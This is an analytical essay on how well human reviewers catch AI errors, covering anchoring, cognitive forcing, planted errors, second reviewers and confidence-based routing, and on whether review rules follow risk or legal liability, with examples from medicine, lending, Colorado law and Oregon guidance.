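A reviewer has the best chance of improving on a strong AI system when she has information the system lacks, as the loan officer with the pay slips does. If the loan officer sees only the data the system used, requiring her to decide the largest loans may satisfy a regulator but lower accuracy.

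### Judging before seeing the answer

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked online participants to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Participants were less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions with cognitive forcing than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the cognitive forcing designs less, which matters for reviewers who have to use them all day.

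Evidence from medicine is weaker. A 2014 trial with medical students, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), found that training in cognitive forcing didn't reduce diagnostic errors, though the trial didn't involve AI. The heart-sound experiment tested the idea with AI advice, which participants were randomly assigned to see before or after giving their first answer. Judging first didn't produce the expected improvement in overall accuracy. In the final block, when all the advice was wrong, people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice immediately. This difference doesn't establish that judging first is harmful, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely.

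The damage happened when people changed their first answers, which the procedure allowed. An organization could instead record the reviewer's first answer and, if it differs from the AI's, send the case to a second person who sees neither answer. These studies did not test that design. It would keep the reviewer from abandoning a correct judgment, and its cost would depend on how often the reviewer and the AI disagree. It may be too expensive to use for every refund, but it is feasible for a few high-stakes decisions a week.

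Judging first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues point out that it could preserve diagnostic skills. It also produces the evidence of independent judgment that Colorado's rules reward.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations are meant to help reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Images showing which part of an X-ray the model had relied on didn't significantly reduce this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant to the disease. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from explanations across their 106 experiments.

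Citations can make reviewers more likely to miss errors. The study of 46 physicians looked at questions on which the doctor and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the AI's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted the AI's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Advice with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole change. If they do, citations raise doctors' accuracy by 43 points when the AI is right and lower it by 57 when the AI is wrong. Citations would then make doctors more accurate overall if the AI were right in more than 57% of these disagreements.

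That trade-off is reasonable for a doctor who wants advice, but poor for an organization that relies on her to catch errors. Of every 100 wrong answers that doctors could have corrected from their own knowledge, they would accept 8 if the answers came without a citation and 65 if they came with one. For high-stakes cases, a link to a source is useful only if the reviewer has time to open it and check that it supports the claim.

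### Accountability and planted errors

Some experimental evidence supports making reviewers answerable for their decisions. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who were told they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than students who were accountable for other things or for nothing. So whether accountability helps depends on what the organization measures. Having reviewers sign their decisions adds little if their manager asks only about speed, as in Cigna's monthly scorecard.

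Reviewers are also hard to hold accountable for errors that nobody sees. If 1% of AI outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time, so a bonus for accuracy gives her almost no reason to read the outputs.

Organizations can plant errors in a reviewer's files, which makes errors less rare and helps estimate how many the reviewer misses. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends that executives use planted errors to test whether oversight works, and that they set limits beyond which the AI must defer to a person. The European supervisor's checklist also recommends planting errors. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 files a month, ten of which contain real errors, and the organization adds 40 faulty ones. Errors then rise from 1% to almost 5% of her files. If she finds 24 of the 40 planted errors, she is probably also missing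 around four of the ten real ones, provided the planted errors resemble them.

Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare objects in pictures, and most didn't work. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback did help, and people kept some of the benefit when targets became rare again. Part of the improvement came from people being more willing to report a target, which also causes more false alarms. Because the study used pictures, the method needs testing on text and numbers before anyone assumes it works for loan files.

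Planting errors to test reviewers is harder when a rule sends only a few cases to people. If a specialist reviews 20 high-stakes cases a year, one of which contains an error, adding 40 planted cases would triple her work. Separate practice sessions with past cases would be more practical, although she would know that she was being tested.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer is a weaker safeguard for serious decisions when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If the same features mislead both, so that they miss the same errors, they still miss 20%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* applies this reasoning to doctors and language models, and proposes that hospitals check whether the two err on the same cases before using either as a backup for the other.

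Two people who see the same AI output are likely to make related mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook problems that the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions. After training about automation bias, people followed wrong instructions less often but overlooked just as many problems.

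People also tend to read too much into an AI's agreement with them. Alex Moehring, an economist who studies human-AI collaboration, told MIT IDE that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, an officer who notices a gap in an applicant's salary payments may feel more certain when the software recommends refusal, even though the recommendation is based on the same gap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that if the overlap is severe and people ignore it, AI alone is the better choice whenever it is more accurate than the person.

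The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. This is sensible but may not be enough if both look at the same two photographs. A second reviewer of high-stakes cases is more useful if she doesn't know the first reviewer's or the AI's answer and has a different source of evidence, such as a phone call to the applicant.

### Shorter queues

Heavy workloads appear in most accounts of failed review, so fewer cases per person should help, but little direct evidence shows how many cases are too many. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people in small workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.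 The workshops explored how people experience oversight and weren't designed to compare workloads of different sizes.

A large trial in English breast screening, without AI, suggests that long sessions don't always make reviewers miss more. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second radiologist read each batch of mammograms in the opposite order from the first, so that the two wouldn't both be tired when they read the same images. Among about 1.2 million women, this made no difference to the number of cancers found. These specialists had one task, like the participants in the 1993 flight simulation who only had to watch for faults and did it well. Freeing reviewers from competing tasks therefore has better support than any particular limit on how many cases they review.

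A rule that sends fewer cases to reviewers may not give them more time for each one. If a company cuts reviews from 10,000 to 1,000 a month and keeps only one of its ten reviewers, that reviewer still has 1,000 files a month. The files will also be harder than before, so the reviewer will have less time than each one needs.

### Giving people only the cases where they add accuracy

The remedies so far try to improve the reviewer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, instead changed which cases people receive. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability *x* that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted *x* to match how often such statements were actually true.

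If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when *x* is above 0.5, and it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they can see *x*. A statement should go to a person only if

**V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)**

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI was completely unsure (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, while the AI would have been right half the time. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI would have alone. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and give people only the ones in between. A second stage tested this rule and several alternatives on about 2,000 new participants.

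| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without the estimate otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people with the estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having people decide all of them with AI advice. Once the statements were divided, showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference. An organization could therefore hide the AI's output from reviewers to avoid anchoring them, with little loss in performance.

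People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was unsure. Overconfidence in their own judgment was the main cause of their lower accuracy, and reduced effort explained only a small part of it. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier experiment with professional radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and a colleague, also found that each case should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The radiologists gave their own information about the right weight, but gave the AI's only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

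These people relied on the AI too little, whereas the doctors listening to heart sounds relied on it too much. The findings are compatible if people give advice a moderate weight that changes little with its quality. They then lose accuracy by giving a good system too little weight and a failing one too much. A reviewer can avoid both mistakes only if someone tells her how accurate the system has recently been on similar cases.

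Dividing decisions between people and AI adds less value as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and access to the web, the share of statements that should go to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. The AI alone would get 86.4% right, and the best division would add only 0.4 points. If people made every decision after seeing the model's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83%. These figures are predictions based on the first experiment, whose participants were members of the public, not specialists with their own files.

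The results support sending hard cases to a person when the AI is unsure, but they also show that the benefit can be modest. People still got 38% of the most uncertain statements wrong, so a hard case may need more evidence as well as a human reader. Any rule based on confidence also requires someone to check a random sample of the cases the AI decides alone, because the AI may be wrong even when it is confident.

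An organization can't tell from high stakes alone whether a reviewer will help. The earlier formula for deciding when a review is worth its cost counted only the errors a reviewer would correct. It should also subtract the right answers she would change to wrong ones. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 of 100 high-stakes cases, and a reviewer corrects two of its five errors but changes four right answers to wrong ones, leaving 93 right decisions. If each wrong decision costs someone €20,000, her review adds €40,000 of harm. If each costs €200,000, it adds €400,000.

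## Whether the criteria follow risk or liability

A reviewer who reduces the number of correct decisions from 95 to 93 out of 100 makes the system worse, but an organization could still have a reason to employ her. If someone sues over one of the seven wrong decisions, the organization can show that a qualified person looked at the file. Several scholars argue that reviewers often serve this purpose more than they prevent mistakes. Defenders of liability reply that the fear of lawsuits makes organizations careful where mistakes do the most harm.

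### What each explanation predicts

An organization whose criteria follow risk would require more review when errors are more likely, more harmful or harder to undo, whether or not the person harmed can sue. It would also give reviewers the time and information they need to find errors, and measure how many they find.

If the criteria follow liability, we would expect organizations to require review mostly where somebody could sue or a regulator could impose a fine. We would expect them to leave out cases that fall just outside a legal definition, even if those cases are equally dangerous, and to care more about having a record of the review than about its quality.

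Both explanations predict that a bank will review loan refusals, because a refusal can hurt the applicant and also land the bank in court. Distinguishing between the explanations requires cases where the risk of harm is high and the legal exposure is low, or the reverse.

| Trigger | Fits risk | Fits liability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of decision | The EU's lists mostly name decisions that can do serious harm | The AI Act's list ignores error rates and leaves out frozen bank accounts and private renting | Risk explains the subjects, and legal definitions explain the boundaries |
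| Influence of the AI | A wrong score does little harm if the recruiter hardly uses it | A New York employer can escape the law by cutting a score's weight from 40% to a third | Mostly liability |
| Risk score | Canada's questions cover severity and reversibility | Outsiders can rarely enforce the score, so liability explains little | Risk, weakened by the staff time that a low score saves |
| Adverse decision | Wrongly refused patients may go without care | Refused patients are also the ones who complain and sue | The evidence can't separate them |
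| Confidence or track record | Swedish screening gave the highest-scoring mammograms a second reader | Utah's pilot puts a doctor's name on every prescription | Mostly risk |
| Cost of a mistake | Large and irreversible losses get more review | Contracts and regulators add to the cost of some mistakes | Often the organization's own losses, which neither explanation covers |

The rules do worse on the quality of review. Hardly any set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The European supervisor's checklist comes closest, with maximum workloads and planted errors, but it is only a self-assessment aid. Colorado's rules let an employer use the reviewer's time as evidence in its defence.

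### People who absorb the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with automated systems can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver rather than the machine.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. The operators made the accident worse, but managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los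 Angeles Times* attributed it primarily to human error in a headline.

Certification can have the same effect. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish points out that if the pilot then fails, as happened in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Similarly, an AI supplier whose instructions require human review can say that the reviewer should have stopped a wrong output, even if experiments suggest that most reviewers would have missed it.

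In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver, who may have been watching a video, didn't brake in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's presence didn't spare Uber all of the cost, because the company had settled with the victim's family.

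Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's article is also about how the American public assigns blame, which can influence courts but isn't the same as legal liability.

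An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so a bank can't escape a claim just by blaming its own loan officer. Shifting liability works better between organizations. For example, a software supplier may escape liability if the reviewer works for its customer. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes an American legal doctrine under which a skilled professional, such as a doctor, can break the chain of causation between a manufacturer and the person its product injured.

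### Nine reasons to involve a person

Preventing errors and absorbing blame are only two of the possible reasons for human review. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person can have in an automated decision. Three reduce harm: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, and slowing the system down. Two are closer to the liability explanation: answering for the result, and signaling that somebody has acted on the risk. The remaining four are giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, preserving jobs, and helping people use the system.

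These other roles complicate the test. A court might keep a human judge for sentencing even if software predicted reoffending more accurately, because a defendant deserves to have a person consider the case and explain the sentence. The court would be giving up some accuracy, but not necessarily to avoid liability.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role a human reviewer should play, because each role requires different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains a decision only needs to understand it. A reviewer who is there to take the blame just has to be present. An outsider can use the same reasoning to guess a reviewer's real role from the reviewer's powers. If an insurer lets its doctors sign denials but doesn't give them patient files, the doctors can't be there mainly to correct medical errors.

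Law can encourage human involvement even where nobody is liable for harm. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection, the team worked with regulators to ensure it qualified as decision support under the FDA's test rather than as a diagnostic device. This is direct evidence that a legal boundary influenced the product's design, although it doesn't show the design was unsafe.

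A human decision-maker can also make an official decision harder to challenge. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that the secrecy of the algorithm used to evaluate them violated their right to due process. Crootof and colleagues note that such claims are harder to win if a person took part in the decision.

The law can also discourage human review. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because human involvement would raise expectations of a costly legal analysis of each video. In medicine, if following an accurate AI system became the accepted standard of care, doctors who overrode it and were wrong could be liable for malpractice. Doctors would still be involved, but they would have a reason to defer to the system. The liability explanation therefore predicts that organizations will choose whichever arrangement has lower legal costs, which won't always mean more human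 review.

### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green objects that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Green also argues that, by assuming otherwise, the policies make agencies and the public more comfortable with flawed algorithms and shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

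Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid investigating the wrong person. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but more senior people had decided to give them such a tool.

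In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence.

Green would replace this kind of human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, the agency has to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited. For others, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could largely decide. If the decision needs much judgment and the algorithm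 is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. In between, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only if research showed that it helped. The agency would have to test whether it helps in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

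This proposal rightly requires an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them. But the process would be slow, and elected councillors may approve a harmful system that voters like. The evidence on oversight is more mixed than when Green wrote. Colorado's child welfare teams, for instance, made better choices with a score they were free to ignore. That result weakens the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports testing each arrangement, since nobody could have known without the trial that this one worked.

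In a related analysis of UK and EU law, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the reviewer do.

### When liability is a good substitute for risk

An organization that cares only about money can still behave well if it has to pay for the harm it causes. Some people want stronger liability for AI companies for this reason, and Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes their hope that it will start a "race to the top" on safety. If courts made organizations pay the full cost of every mistake, organizations would review the same decisions whether they followed liability or risk.

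The earlier formula, which weighs the expected harm from an error (*p* × *H*) against the cost of a review (*c*), shows when this fails. An organization that considers only its own liability leaves a case unreviewed if

**p × q × H < c**

where *q* is the share of the harm that it expects to pay for. If *q* is 1, the two formulas are the same. In the earlier example of a €5 review and a €2,000 error, any error rate above 0.25% justified a review. If only one victim in 20 gets compensation, *q* is 5%, and the organization saves money by skipping review until the error rate reaches 5%.

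With 10,000 cases and an error rate of 1%, the errors do €200,000 of harm. Reviewing every case would cost €50,000, but the organization expects to pay only €10,000 in compensation, so it has no financial reason to review anything.

Many of the cases already described have a low *q*. Rejected job applicants don't know that a score counted against them. Cigna expected few patients to appeal. Hardly anyone sues over a €40 refund, and Doctronic's terms of service capped damages. *Humans Outside the Loop* adds that contracts limiting liability distance AI makers from the harm their products cause and make victims less likely to recover anything. Courts could correct for this by awarding 20 times the harm when only one victim in 20 sues, but they rarely calculate damages that way. *q* can also exceed 1, when a fine is larger than the harm, and then an organization may review too much.

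Courts that value harm correctly can still create a bad incentive if a reviewer's signature reduces what the organization pays. Suppose the organization would owe the full €200,000 without a reviewer but only €120,000 with one, because the decisions look more careful. A reviewer who corrects nothing would then cost €50,000 and save €80,000. Liability reflects risk only if courts ask whether the review could have caught the error, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

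### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of what courts might reward. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025), an article in Brown University's medical magazine, reports that people considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality. The study's figures below come from a summary by AZmed, which sells AI software for radiology.

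In 2026 the team published a second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In it, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag, and in the other, both before and after.

| What the jurors read | Share who faulted the radiologist |
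|---|---|
| Brain bleed: AI flagged it | 72.9% |
| Brain bleed: AI missed it too | 50.0% |
| Brain bleed: AI flagged it, but jurors learned that half of its flags are false | 48.8% |
| Lung cancer: AI flagged it | 78.7% |
| Lung cancer: AI missed it too | 63.5% |
| Second experiment: radiologist read the scan once | nearly 75% |
| Second experiment: radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

The second reading reduced blame by about 22 percentage points, although the radiologist missed the bleed both times. This is rational because malpractice liability depends on whether a doctor took reasonable care, and reading a scan twice is some evidence of that. But a hospital could adopt the procedure for its legal benefit without knowing whether it helps patients. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't improve overall accuracy.

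The results also give radiologists a reason to accept the AI's warnings. A radiologist who dismisses a flag and turns out to be wrong faces more blame, while one who orders an unnecessary test probably won't face a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this caution subjects patients to anxiety, discomfort and extra tests. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong removed the extra blame in the first experiment, so a hospital that wants its radiologists to override incorrect flags should keep a record of those error rates and be ready to show them in court.

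Following AI advice may protect a doctor even when the advice is bad. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which people judged a physician choosing a dose of a chemotherapy drug. They viewed the physician more favorably for accepting the AI's advice, especially when the AI recommended standard care, and even when following the advice harmed the patient. If doctors expect real juries to react this way, liability may encourage the automation bias that human review is meant to counteract.

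None of the participants heard expert witnesses or debated a verdict with other jurors, and most real malpractice cases settle before trial. AJMC (2026) also notes that the second experiment didn't test whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### Contracts, insurance and Colorado's division of fault

Organizations also use contracts to decide who is responsible for a missed error. AI developers' clauses requiring customers to provide a human reviewer mostly cover areas where mistakes can do great harm, which fits the risk explanation. The clauses also let the developer argue after an accident that the customer broke the rules.

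The Colorado Act limits how far a contract can shift liability in discrimination cases. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the employer and 30% to the developer. The employer owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. A contract that makes the employer cover the developer's $30,000 is void if that share is for the developer's own acts or omissions.

Despite the ban, a developer can rely on such a clause if it supplied the information the Act requires and the employer used the tool in a way the developer hadn't intended, documented or marketed. This gives developers a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. They can also write review duties into the contract, and could point to a skipped review when the court divides the fault.

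Human review doesn't guarantee a defence in Colorado. Complying with the Act doesn't excuse a violation of any other law, and neither does the fact that software contributed to the decision. An employer with complete records of signed reviews can still lose a discrimination case, so to that extent the Act makes liability depend on the harm.

In other ways, the Act moved away from risk. Its 2024 predecessor imposed a duty of care and required impact assessments, which would have made companies look for harm in advance. Mondaq (2026) reports that the new Act replaced both with disclosure and three years of records. The Act also exempts most hospital decisions about patients and treats insurers as compliant if they fall under a separate Colorado insurance law. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid regulating the same decision twice, but these exceptions depend on who makes the decision, not on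 how much harm a mistake would do.

The Act leaves companies free to buy insurance, but some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, applying to any use of AI, for several types of professional and management policy. These exclusions depend on whether AI played a part in the harm, so adding a human reviewer wouldn't restore the cover.

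The effect of insurance on review is hard to predict. A company without insurance has to pay for its own mistakes, so it may check more carefully, unless it is too poor to pay a large claim anyway. An insurer that wanted better review could charge less to companies whose reviewers catch more of the errors planted to test them.

### "It's on me" in Oregon

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), two pages of guidance for state agencies, has elements of both the risk and liability explanations. Under the guidance, human review is complete when a responsible person confirms, before the output goes out or a decision takes effect, that the output is factually correct and appropriate for its use, and that they are willing to stand behind it.

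For a low-risk internal use, the guidance gives the reviewer three checks. The first two are to scan the output and to verify critical facts "that would cause harm if wrong", such as names, dates and amounts. This follows risk. But the third check concerns the reviewer, who must be able to honestly accept responsibility and say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that."

A person can sincerely say that she is willing to take the blame for a document she hasn't read properly. The check measures that willingness, which depends on her confidence as well as on the output. People in the Wikipedia experiment were often confident and wrong. The person a mistake would hurt might not be okay with it, and the guidance includes no check for that.

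The sentence fits especially badly with another part of the guidance, which allows sampling for repetitive work such as converting scanned forms into text. Suppose 40 of 2,000 forms contain errors and an employee checks 100 forms. Her sample will include about two of the 40. She can take responsibility for having sampled properly, but she can't know that the other 1,900 forms are right.

The guidance also lets agencies record a review with little evidence that it took place. An agency needs a log only if it considers one appropriate, and in many cases an ordinary action such as signing a document or closing a ticket is enough. This avoids pointless paperwork for minor tasks, but a closed ticket doesn't show what the employee checked. The guidance also doesn't specify how much time the employee should have for the review.

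Still, "on me" probably means professional responsibility rather than personal liability, since Oregon law generally makes the public body cover claims over what its employees do at work. The flight simulation described earlier suggests that this kind of accountability can help. The guidance also asks agencies for more detailed review requirements and concrete safeguards for higher-risk uses. A better check for the reviewer would be "I compared these facts with these sources, and I had time to do it."

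### Cases that count against the liability explanation

Liability doesn't easily explain the use of second readers in a Swedish breast screening trial. Sweden compensates injured patients through an insurance system that doesn't require them to prove a doctor was at fault, so radiologists have less reason to collect evidence for a lawsuit. The trial still assigned a second reader to the scans most likely to show cancer, and it measured how many cancers the program missed.

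Autonomous diagnosis is another counterexample to the claim that companies keep a person in the process mainly to absorb blame. Digital Diagnostics removed the doctor's review of its eye-screening software's results and accepted liability for the diagnosis. Crootof and colleagues note that the system has malpractice insurance because it works without a human reviewer.

Canada's directive also requires human decisions even though departments have little to fear if they don't comply. It is an internal policy, and by its third review the government had not disciplined anyone for breaking it. Utah's newer medical pilots return to full review after a severe adverse event, which makes sense if the state is worried about patients. The state may also want to avoid a scandal, but that is a different concern from legal liability.

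Other cases fit neither explanation well. German tax offices check some returns that their software would accept in order to protect the state's revenue, although no taxpayer would sue over a bill that was too low. Banks keep people in charge of trades for a similar reason, and Cigna let doctors sign denials in batches because reviewing each claim cost more than paying for the test. An organization's own costs may explain as much about who gets a human review as risk to others and liability do.

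### What the evidence can't separate

Rules on health insurance refusals are the hardest to classify because a wrong refusal can both leave a patient without care and lead to a lawsuit. A company worried about either would have a clinician check refusals. Either concern could also explain human review of loan refusals and the EU's two-person check for biometric matches. Lawmakers may have exempted police and border control from that check because they thought a delay in those fields would be dangerous too, so the exemptions may follow risk even though they appear not to.

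The wording of a public policy is also weak evidence of why an organization adopted it. A hospital might publish a rule about patient safety that it adopted because its insurer insisted. Or a company's doctors might want a rule to protect patients, and its lawyers might then write it in the language of compliance. The verdicts in the first table therefore describe how well the rules fit each explanation, not why organizations adopted them.

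Internal documents are better evidence, but they usually become public only after a leak or a lawsuit. Cigna's estimates of savings and appeals came from such documents, and a court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records about its tool. Companies that haven't been sued could have different motives.

Researchers could better tell whether review criteria follow risk or liability by studying cases where the law changes but the risk doesn't. In the UK, organizations no longer need a legal exception to automate most significant decisions based on ordinary personal data, but this change didn't affect how accurate their software is. Organizations that keep reviewing the cases where errors are likely and drop the rest are probably following risk, while those that stop reviewing regardless of the error rate probably reviewed decisions for legal reasons before.

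The opposite test is to look for a change in risk under the same law, such as a software update that doubles the error rate for applicants with foreign qualifications. An employer whose criteria follow risk would send more of those applications to a human reviewer. Colorado will require employers to keep records that could help show whether they do this, but not to publish them.
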